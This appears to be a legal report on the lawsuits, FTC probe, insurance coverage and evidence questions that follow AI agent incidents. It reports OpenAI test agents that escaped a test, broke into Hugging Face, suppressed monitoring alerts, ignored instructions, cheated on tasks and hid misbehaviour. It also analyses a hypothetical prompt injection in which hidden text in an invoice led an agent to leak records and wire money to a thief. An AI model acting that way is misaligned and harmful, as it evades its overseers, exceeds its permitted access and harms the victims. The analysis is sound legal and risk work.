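The intrusion also affected people who had stored material with Hugging Face. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) reports that the agents downloaded private code and data and made some of it public. Intellectual property law is unsettled on whether a developer is liable for an agent's copying.

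Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the models did and for $100 million worth of computing power, to help Hugging Face's users build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

The plaintiff in the September lawsuit is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose computers the agents did not attack. California's hacking law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, so LASST relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law. That statute lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that violates another law, if the plaintiff has lost money or property because of that practice.

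LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the intrusion. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in the case of a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can object that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, or that the staff spent the time preparing to sue.

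The complaint must also show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Its best evidence may be that OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, after it had taken the compromised system offline. But knowledge that agents had escaped a test would not by itself prove that OpenAI knew they would break into Hugging Face.

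LASST also cites section 1714.46, California's bar on blaming the AI, but that section does not supply the knowledge that the hacking law requires.

LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not seek damages. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI called the intrusion serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not need to show an injury of his own. In November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, a condition that threatens the health, safety or comfort of a large number of people. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety. The complaint describes models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour.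 It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

According to EconoTimes, California says OpenAI privately told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that agents caused earlier harm in May and June by uploading thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and making about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

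The state wants an order to stop the alleged nuisance, the surrender or return of money from unlawful practices, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face.

Public nuisance is the less certain claim. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta can argue that OpenAI also knew about the danger from its agents. OpenAI can reply that it was running an internal test, not promoting a harmful product to the public.

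OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The allegations in both lawsuits are unproved.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices. It also planned to seek information from METR. Anthropic's models had broken out of tests and entered other organisations' systems too, according to Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*

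On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. According to a single unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

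Ferguson's record may help a vendor. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people could misuse it. Zweifel-Keegan recounts that the FTC cancelled its order in 2025. A platform provider could likewise argue that it should not be liable because an attacker misused its product. The distributor would answer that Rytr's own users might have misused its tool, whereas here a stranger turned the provider's product against its customer.

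### What carries over to a hijack

In comments on agent security, Anthropic observes that NIST's frameworks cover outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse AI, but not harm that an agent causes without either. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which no outsider hijacked OpenAI's agents, belongs to the category the frameworks omit. The distributor's hijack, by contrast, was an attack by an outsider.

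| Issue | Hugging Face | The distributor's hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Who was running the agent | OpenAI, which also developed the model | The distributor, on two other companies' technology |
| Another wrongdoer to blame | None | The attacker |
| Contractual cap on the victim's claim | None reported | $120,000 for the distributor, none for its customers |
| Safeguards | OpenAI switched off filters for the test | Depends on the provider's filters and the distributor's settings |

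The vendor of a hijacked agent could argue that it did not know about the attacker. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a Florida case over a university shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker if the agent was built to read strangers' documents, because the vendor can foresee that some will contain hidden instructions, even without knowing who will write them.

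Evidence that a vendor knew of a danger matters in both situations. California is using OpenAI's count of 80 losses of control to show that the company had been warned. The distributor should ask its provider for records of earlier injections against other customers and of what it changed afterwards. The state attorneys general who sent OpenAI a preservation letter asked for a similar history.

If the provider falsely advertised protection against prompt injection, the distributor could also sue for deception under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can recover only money it paid under that law, not damages, so the distributor might get back part of its $120,000 fee but not the $198,000 that the attacker took. Civil penalties go to the government, and a business cannot sue under the FTC Act.

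Vendors do not know how large their exposure is. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Investors will therefore find a vendor's future legal costs hard to estimate. Even if its contracts cap what each customer can claim, people outside those contracts, such as the distributor's customers, could still sue for more.

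## Claiming on insurance

The platform provider's contract caps its liability to the distributor at $120,000, so the distributor's cyber policy is its best chance of recovering most of the $538,000 direct loss. The policy's $3 million limit exceeds the loss, but insurers wrote much of the usual wording with human intruders and deceived employees in mind. The claim may depend on how that wording applies to an agent that used valid credentials to follow a stranger's instructions.

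### Which policy covers which loss

| Loss | Policy most likely to cover it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| $340,000 in response costs | Cyber | Whether a hijack counts as a security failure, and whether the insurer approved the costs |
| $198,000 in stolen payments | Cyber or crime | Whether fraud caused the loss "directly", and whether a sublimit applies |
| Claims by people whose records leaked | Liability section of the cyber policy | Whether the policy covers statutory damages |
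| The distributor's claim against the platform provider | The provider's technology errors and omissions policy | AI exclusions |
| A claim that directors failed to supervise the agent | Directors' and officers' policy | AI exclusions |

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers suppliers against claims that their products or services failed. Directors' and officers' insurance covers managers against claims that they ran the company badly.

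Cyber policies and errors and omissions policies can leave gaps between them. At-Bay (2026), a cyber insurer, explains that a leak of personal data normally falls under a cyber policy, while a client's claim over leaked confidential project data may fall under errors and omissions. If one incident exposes both kinds of data, it's possible that neither policy will cover the whole loss.

General liability insurance, which most businesses carry, is unlikely to help. It covers bodily injury, damage to tangible property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Home Depot tried to claim on it after hackers stole the personal information of tens of millions of customers. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Affirms That Liability Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the company in January 2025 because its policies excluded losses involving electronic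 data.

Crime insurance traditionally covers stolen money. At-Bay says that much of this cover moved to cyber policies as fraudsters began to use email, and that financial fraud made up 30% of its claims in 2025. If the distributor had also bought a crime policy, it should notify both insurers.

### Notice, consent and retentions

Cyber policies usually require notice as soon as practicable after the insured discovers an incident. Their liability sections often cover a claim only if it is made and reported during the policy period, but a customer might sue the distributor 18 months later, when the policy has expired. Most policies accept a "notice of circumstances", which describes an incident that may lead to claims and brings later lawsuits under the current policy. The distributor should send one that includes all 12,400 people, even though nobody has sued yet.

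In California, an insurer that rejects a claim for late notice generally has to show that the delay harmed it. Courts there do not normally apply that rule to a policy that covers only claims reported within the policy period, so a policyholder who misses that deadline can lose coverage.

Many cyber policies also pay only for lawyers, investigators and other firms that the insurer approved in advance. In *Pitzer College v. Indian Harbor* (2019), a college had spent nearly $2 million cleaning up polluted soil before it told its insurer. The California Supreme Court held that an insurer relying on a consent clause must show that the lack of consent harmed it if the policy covers the insured's own losses, but not if it covers liability to others. The distributor's response costs are its own losses, but getting written approval on the first day would still be safer. The distributor should cut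 off the agent's access to the bank without waiting for that approval.

The distributor must also pay the $25,000 retention. Some policies have a separate retention for each kind of cover, so the insured could pay two retentions if a hijack causes both a leak and a theft, unless the policy treats them as one event.

### Whether a prompt injection is unauthorized access

Cyber policies often cover a "security failure", which they may define as unauthorized access to, or use of, the insured's computer system. The insurer could argue that no such failure occurred because the hijacked agent used valid credentials. The attacker might raise the same argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

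Two decisions support the insurer. In *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that sending an email is not by itself unauthorized entry into the recipient's system. In *Universal American* (2015), New York's highest court refused to extend computer fraud cover to false medical claims that authorized users submitted. The users had lied to the company, but its computers had worked as intended.

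The distributor would rely on *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), in which fraudsters used code to make their emails appear to come from a senior executive. Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, still held that the fraudsters had compromised the email system itself by introducing code that changed how it displayed the sender. Hidden text that redirects an agent arguably interferes with a system more seriously than a false sender's name does.

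*Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co* (2018) offers a closer comparison. InComm sold prepaid credits that customers could load onto debit cards by phone. Fraudsters discovered that two simultaneous calls could make its automated phone system redeem the same credit twice, and did this 25,553 times. The Eleventh Circuit held that the callers had "used" InComm's computers by manipulating them. By the same reasoning, the attacker used the distributor's agent when he sent it the invoice. The court did not have to decide whether the callers' use was unauthorized, but the distributor never allowed anyone to use its agent for theft.

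Lawyers have not settled whether cyber insurance covers prompt injection. King and Fishkin, in *Insurance and the Evolving AI Landscape*, expect it to trigger ordinary cyber cover, but warn that it differs from typical hacking and that insurers may dispute coverage. The distributor has the better argument if its policy covers unauthorized *use*, but the insurer has the better argument if the policy covers only unauthorized *entry*.

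Coverage for the response costs may not depend on this dispute. Many cyber policies separately cover the unauthorized disclosure of personal data, however it happened, and the agent emailed 12,400 records to a thief. The distributor should also keep what it tells its bank consistent with what it tells its insurer. If it tells the bank that the attacker never gained access to its systems, the insurer will quote that statement against it.

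### Whether the loss resulted "directly" from fraud

Crime policies, and the crime sections of many cyber policies, cover only losses that result "directly" from computer fraud. Courts disagree about how many steps can come between the fraud and the loss.

In *Medidata*, the Second Circuit treated a direct loss as one with a *proximate cause*, meaning a cause close enough to the loss to count legally as its cause. Medidata's employees had wired the money themselves, believing they were following an executive's orders. The court found that their actions did not break the chain of causation and upheld an award of $5.8 million, including interest.

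In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), a Michigan manufacturer lost about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. Its staff had checked that the supplier's work was complete, chosen which invoices to pay, entered the new bank details and approved each wire. The Sixth Circuit held that the loss was direct even if "direct" meant "immediate", because the company lost the money as soon as it sent it. Travelers also argued that computer fraud required hacking, but the court replied that the insurer could have written that limit into the policy.

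The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), ruling that the insurer did not have to cover the loss. A caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for a formal letter, and the fraudsters emailed one. An employee tried to verify the letter by calling the number printed on it. Apache then paid genuine invoices into the wrong account and claimed a loss of about $2.4 million. The court called the email "merely incidental" to payments that Apache had authorized, and feared that a wider reading would turn computer fraud cover into insurance against all fraud.

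InComm also lost on whether its loss was direct. The Eleventh Circuit held that a direct loss must follow "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". InComm had sent money to a bank account to cover the fraudulent credits, but it could still stop the money from leaving that account, and once saved $1.9 million that way. The loss occurred only when a cardholder bought something and the bank paid the merchant, which could be months after the fraud. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme* (2019) reports that the same court later found a direct loss when a phishing email led to a wire transfer.

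A payment can be a direct loss even if the victim chose to make it. After a ransomware attack, G&G Oil paid about $35,000 in bitcoin to unlock its computers. Claims Journal (2021) reports that lower courts accepted the insurer's argument that this voluntary payment broke the chain of causation, but the Indiana Supreme Court reversed them. The court still did not order the insurer to pay, because G&G Oil also had to show that the attacker had used fraud. The Indiana Lawyer's *Evolving law addresses coverage after hack* reports that the court understood fraud broadly, as obtaining something "by trick".

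The distributor's loss compares well with these. No employee made a decision between the hidden text and the wire transfers, and the money left the distributor's account when the bank carried them out. The agent was the computer that the attacker manipulated, not a person who made an independent choice, even if the insurer calls its processing an intervening step. The lack of human approval therefore helps the distributor here, although it makes the distributor look careless in a negligence case.

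*Pestmaster*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision under California law, is a greater obstacle. The court held that computer fraud cover requires an *unauthorized* transfer. Pestmaster, a pest control company, had authorized a payroll contractor to take money from its account to pay its taxes, and the contractor kept the money. The distributor would argue that it never authorized payments to a thief, whereas Pestmaster had approved the contractor's withdrawals. The insurer would reply that the distributor let its agent send any wire under $50,000. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

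### Exclusions for voluntary payments and authorized users

Some policies exclude losses when the insured, or someone acting with its authority, voluntarily hands over money. An insurer could argue that the agent is the distributor's tool, so the distributor itself made the wire transfers. The distributor would answer that it did not know about the payments, and that software cannot do anything voluntarily. The distributor has a better case than G&G Oil, which knowingly paid its attacker.

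Other policies exclude losses from data that an authorized user enters. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit applied such an exclusion against Aqua Star, a seafood importer whose employee had entered a fraudster's bank details into its system. But the exclusion covered data entered by a "natural person", and an AI agent is not one. If a clerk had asked a hijacked agent to pay invoices, the insurer could point to the clerk, but the clerk would not have entered the attacker's account number.

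The manufacturer in *American Tooling* avoided a similar exclusion for a different reason. Circuit Barrister's *Sixth Circuit* (2018) explains that the policy's definition of data left out instructions to a computer, and the court treated the payment details as instructions. The same reasoning would apply to the tool calls that ordered the distributor's wire transfers. Insurers can close both gaps by rewriting the exclusion, so a deployer should check at each renewal whether the exclusion now mentions software or automated systems.

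### The transfer sublimit when no person fell for the fraud

Policies often divide payment fraud into several kinds:

- *Social engineering:* A fraudster deceives an employee into sending money. The sublimit is usually low.
- *Funds transfer fraud:* An impostor sends the bank an order without the insured's knowledge.
- *Computer fraud:* An attacker manipulates a computer system to move money.

The distributor's hijack has features of all three. The attacker deceived the AI agent rather than an employee. The bank received orders that no employee knew about, but they came from the distributor's own system.

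This uncertainty can help either the insurer or the distributor. If the only available cover requires that an employee was deceived, the insurer may owe nothing for the wires. If the $100,000 sublimit applies only to social engineering and the policy separately covers computer fraud up to its full limit, the distributor could claim the whole $198,000. A sublimit for all "fraudulent transfers", whoever or whatever sent them, would probably apply to the distributor's wires.

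Newer policy wording has not clearly solved this problem. In 2024, the US cyber insurer Coalition introduced an AI endorsement, an addition that changes a policy's terms. Insurance Business' *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* reports that the endorsement extended funds transfer cover to fraudulent requests made with deepfakes or other AI. That helps a company whose employee believes a fake voice, but it is less clear that it covers a plain written request that fools the company's own AI.

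### AI exclusions and their scope

The best-known AI exclusions do not apply to cyber policies. They are three forms that Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for US insurers, released for use from January 2026.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
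| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| W. R. Berkley's PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims connected with almost any use of AI |

The Verisk forms affect a policy only if the insurer adds them. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* reports that the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition. But general liability insurance would probably not have covered the distributor's leak anyway, so the forms make little difference to the distributor. They matter more to a business whose agent could hurt someone, such as an agent that controls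 machinery.

Berkley's exclusion is much wider. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* describes "absolute" exclusions, now appearing in several kinds of management liability insurance, that apply to any use, development or deployment of AI. A director of a company that uses AI could lose cover for a claim even if AI played only a small part in the events.

Such an exclusion could also hurt the distributor indirectly. If the platform provider's errors and omissions policy contained one, the provider would have to pay claims from its own money. The contract does not cap claims by people whose records leaked, and the provider might be unable to pay them.

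If the distributor's cyber policy had an absolute AI exclusion, the insurer would probably use the distributor's replay as evidence that the loss arose from the use of AI. The distributor could argue that theft was the main cause and that AI was only the means. California courts often look for the predominant cause when covered and excluded causes combine to produce an insured's own loss. But a broad exclusion that clearly names AI agents would be hard to overcome.

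### What cyber insurers have changed

Unlike general liability insurers, cyber insurers have mostly moved towards covering AI risks. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for these risks, and At-Bay reported in August 2026 that AI exclusions had not spread widely beyond general liability.

Coalition says in *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) that it included AI events in its basic policy's definition of a security failure because of concerns about prompt injection. In one of its examples, an attacker uses a prompt injection to make a hospital's chatbot reveal patient records, and the hospital has to pay for investigators, lawyers and notification. These expenses closely resemble the distributor's $340,000 in response costs. Coalition's examples of payment fraud involve a tricked employee, so they offer less support for a claim for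 the stolen $198,000.

Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* announces similar cover and mentions prompt injection as a threat, but gives no policy wording. Cowbell designed the product for companies with revenue above $250 million, so the distributor would be too small for it.

A policy that explicitly covers AI can also set a low limit on AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. It adds that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Regulation Tomorrow reported in May 2026 that insurers had begun adding AI sublimits and exclusions to cyber policies as well.

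Many policies still do not mention AI, either to cover it or to exclude it. Insurers call the possible AI-related losses under these policies *silent AI exposure*. Courts usually resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote the policy, which can help the insured, but the insured may have to sue to benefit.

### Policies written for AI, and what a coverage study measured

A few companies sell policies specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. Armilla publicly says that its policy, backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, covers "AI Agent Failures", and the maximum rose to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies that pass an audit against its own standard for agents. Testudo began selling AI liability cover in January 2026.

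These are mainly liability policies, which pay claims that others bring against the insured. They might cover a lawsuit by the distributor's customers, but not necessarily the money stolen from the distributor. Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies adding cover for problems such as model errors.

The study compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each one from public evidence and discussed their disagreements. They found a visible position in 461 cases:

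| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: public materials offer cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent: cover depends on disputed wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures describe what insurers said in public, so the 52.7% does not measure a company's chance of having a claim paid. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even when they had not seen the contract, and they warn that a stricter test would find much less cover. Fourteen of the 26 products were AI policies or endorsements, which helps explain why offers of cover outnumber exclusions.

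The study found no product that explicitly covers the lethal trifecta of powers that the distributor's agent had. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three before relying on insurance. In a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents, they found that the amount of advertised cover had little connection with what went wrong. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, although it caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

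As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on insurance for a hijacked agent, and no insurer was known to have announced paying such a claim. The insurer At-Bay has received several claims from customers whose AI access keys were stolen. In one case, the thief's use of the account pushed the customer's monthly bill to nearly $100,000. These thieves impersonated the customers rather than hijacking an agent. Insurers may have paid for hijacks that they recorded as ordinary fraud or data breaches.

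### Attacks by states

Many policies exclude war, and insurers have tried to apply that exclusion to cyberattacks. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. The US government blamed Russia's military. Merck's property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that this wording required military action and did not cover the attack on Merck. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear their appeal.

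Lloyd's responded to the same problem by requiring clearer exclusions. Since 31 March 2023, stand-alone cyber policies in its market have had to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's security or its ability to function. Insurers can choose among several model clauses, and the strictest excludes any loss from a state's cyber operation.

A theft from one distributor would fall far below the minimum threshold. But under the strictest clause, the distributor could lose its cover if the attacker worked for a government, as some North Korean thieves do. The insurer would have to prove that connection, and a security company's suspicion might not be enough. The distributor should therefore avoid speculating about a state's involvement in its notice to the insurer.

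### Wrong answers on the application

An insurer that finds a serious error in the application may try to *rescind* the policy, cancelling it from the start and returning the premium. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, had told Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall and not for its servers. Travelers sued in July, and the company agreed to rescission in August, so the case doesn't show how a court would have treated the answer.

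Insurers now have reason to ask similar questions about agents. Suppose the distributor's application said that an employee confirmed every change to a supplier's bank details by phone. That may have been true until the company introduced its agent, which can pay new accounts under $50,000 without anyone's approval. In California, an insurer can rescind a policy over even an innocent misstatement if it was important to the insurer's decision. The distributor would need to show when it gave the answer, what the question meant and whether the policy required it to report later changes.

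UK law usually treats businesses' honest mistakes less severely. If an insurer would still have sold the policy but at twice the price, it pays half the claim, so the distributor would receive $207,500 of a $415,000 claim. The insurer can treat the policy as void if the business misled it deliberately or recklessly, or if the insurer would not have sold the policy on any terms.

### The distributor's claim

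The table assumes that the insurer applies the sublimit first and then subtracts the $25,000 retention once.

| How the policy applies | Response costs covered | Stolen payments covered | Insurer pays | Distributor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both, with the transfer sublimit | $340,000 | $100,000 | $415,000 | $123,000 |
| Covers both, without the sublimit | $340,000 | $198,000 | $513,000 | $25,000 |
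| Covers only the response costs | $340,000 | $0 | $315,000 | $223,000 |
| Covers only the payments, with the sublimit | $0 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $463,000 |
| Absolute AI exclusion, or rescission | $0 | $0 | $0 | $538,000 |

The first row is the most likely result if the policy covers unauthorized disclosure of data and its sublimit applies to all fraudulent transfers. The insurer would then pay about 77% of the direct loss. If the policy subtracted a separate $25,000 retention from each kind of loss after applying the sublimit, the payment would fall to $390,000.

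The distributor may need the rest of its policy for lawsuits. If one $3 million limit applied to everything, a $415,000 payment would leave $2,585,000. That would cover the minimum statutory damages for the 3,900 Californians ($417,300) but not the maximum ($3,116,100). Under many cyber policies, legal defense costs also reduce the limit.

### The insurer's right to pursue the vendor

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the insured's rights against whoever caused the loss (*subrogation*). The distributor's insurer could sue the platform provider, but it would have no better rights than the distributor, so the contract's $120,000 cap would apply to it too. In 2025, ACE American brought a subrogation case against two technology companies after paying a staffing company's claim over a cyberattack.

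The insurer and the distributor may both want the provider's $120,000. Many US states follow the *made-whole rule*, under which the insured recovers its full loss before the insurer receives anything. The distributor would then keep the $120,000 and reduce its uninsured loss from $123,000 to $3,000. But a policy can override the rule with clear wording. If the policy gave the insurer priority, the insurer would take the $120,000 and the distributor would still bear its $123,000 loss. If they shared the money in proportion to their losses, the distributor would receive about $27,400.

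The distributor can damage these rights without meaning to. Some technology contracts contain a waiver of subrogation, which stops the customer's insurer from suing the vendor. Policies often allow the insured to sign such a waiver before a loss, but not after it. If the provider offered to refund three months' fees ($30,000) in return for dropping all claims, the distributor could put the $415,000 payment at risk by accepting without the insurer's consent.

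## Proving the hijack to a court or an insurer

The distributor will use much the same file for its insurance claim, its dispute with the bank and any lawsuit, but each requires proof of different facts. A prosecutor must show who wrote the hidden text. The bank could accept that a thief wrote it and still refuse a refund, if it can prove it followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

### Who must prove what

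| Audience | Who must prove what | Standard | Facts that matter most | Records that prove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | The claimant proves breach, causation and loss. A defendant who blames someone else usually proves that party's fault | More likely than not | What the agent read and did, and which precaution would have prevented the loss | Execution log, original invoice, that day's settings, replay results |
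| Criminal court | The prosecutor proves that the defendant planted the text and meant to defraud | Beyond reasonable doubt | Who wrote the text and who received the money | Email headers, sign-in records, receiving banks' records, seized devices |
| Data protection authority | The controller shows that its security was appropriate and its notice timely. To impose a fine, the authority must find an intentional or negligent violation | Depends on national law | When staff learned of the leak, whose data left, what the agent could access | Outgoing email, note of discovery, breach register, permission settings |
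| Bank | The bank proves that it followed the security procedure in good faith. A customer relying on the exception for outside causes proves that the order did not come through its own people or systems | More likely than not, if the dispute reaches court | What the two had agreed, and what the bank could see | Account agreement, written limits, payment orders, the bank's alerts |
| Insurer | The policyholder proves a covered loss and its amount. The insurer proves that an exclusion applies | More likely than not, if the dispute reaches court | How the money and data left, what they cost, whether declared controls were running | Bank statements, bills, cause report, control logs |

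The distributor does not need a replay for every row. The outgoing email alone proves to a data protection authority that 12,400 records left.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the system enforced. One remark at a public event is not a legal standard, but the distributor would want these records for most of the items in the table.

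### Authenticating the log in a US court

Before a jury can see the log, the distributor must show that the log is what the distributor claims it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can meet this standard by describing the process or system that made the record and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

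That once required a witness in the courtroom. In Chelsea Manning's 2013 court-martial, the judge would admit a saved web page only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland. Since December 2017, two further rules have let a party use a written certificate instead, as *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains:

- *Rule 902(13)* covers records that an electronic system generates. An engineer at the platform provider could certify how the harness records tool calls and that it does so accurately.
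- *Rule 902(14)* covers copies. The technician who copied the log could certify that its hash matches the original's.

The distributor must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the certificate and the record. If nobody disputes them, neither the engineer nor the technician has to testify about authenticity.

A court can reject a vague certificate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. In one, a Mississippi court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The essay argues that such rulings confuse authenticity with reliability, which is a separate and harder test. Even so, the distributor's certificate should address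 accuracy. Thirteen of the 19 opinions also mentioned a simpler route, testimony from a witness who knows the system.

If the platform provider is the defendant, it may not want to help. The distributor could then question one of the provider's engineers under oath. Courts also often accept a document as genuine when the opposing party produced it from its own files.

### Hearsay and the agent's "confession"

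Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as a *person's* assertion, so most machine records are not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker labelled with GPS coordinates on a Google Earth image was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically.

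An execution log mixes machine entries with people's words:

| Part of the file | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|
| Times, tool calls and account numbers recorded by the harness | Usually not, because no person made the entry |
| The clerk's request and the hidden text | Usually not, because an instruction asserts nothing and the distributor offers it only to show what the agent received |
| An employee's message saying that the agent paid a thief | Yes, if the distributor offers it to prove that this happened |
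| The agent's written reasoning | Not on the usual view, but lawyers dispute this |

A court can still admit hearsay under an exception, and the most useful one here covers records that a business makes routinely. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. A federal appeals court held that the exception covered the accounts, dates and times but not the messages, because Facebook did not check or rely on what users wrote. By the same reasoning, the provider's records could prove when the agent opened the invoice, but not that anything written in the invoice was true. The distributor's investigation report would probably not qualify either. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a routine business record, because the report was useful mainly for litigation rather than for running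 the railway.

A technician might ask the agent why it paid, and the agent might write that the invoice tricked it. On the usual view, the hearsay rule does not exclude that explanation, because no person made the statement. The law blog internetcases (2025) argues that the rule may apply if someone supplied the facts in the prompt, because the output may only rephrase that person's claims. The explanation would be open to that objection if the technician's question mentioned the hidden text.

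No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin regards this as a gap in the law. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which ones a jury hears. Because a statement by a party's "agent or employee" about their work is admissible against that party, courts would then have to decide whether "agent" covers software.

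Reasoning that the agent wrote during the incident is better evidence than a later admission that it was hijacked. If that reasoning repeats a phrase found only in the hidden text, this shows that the model had processed the text, whether or not its stated reasons were the real ones.

### Expert evidence under Rule 702

A log can show a sequence of events, but the distributor needs an expert to explain why the hidden text caused the payments. Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the party offering it shows that, more likely than not:

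1. it will help the jury or judge;
2. it rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging whether a method is reliable, including whether it can be tested, its known error rate, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. California's state courts put more weight on general acceptance when a scientific technique is new.

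| Method | Testing | Error rate | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching account numbers and times across logs | Either side can repeat the search | Very low for exact matches in complete logs, but it misses reworded text | Ordinary forensic practice |
| Repeated replay | Either side can rerun it while the model version exists | The confidence interval covers random variation, not mistakes in rebuilding the agent's input | Controlled comparison is standard science, but its use on hijacked agents is new |
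| AI-based attribution | Developers have tested the tools on benchmarks | From about 6% to 35% wrong in two 2026 studies | Too new to have general acceptance |

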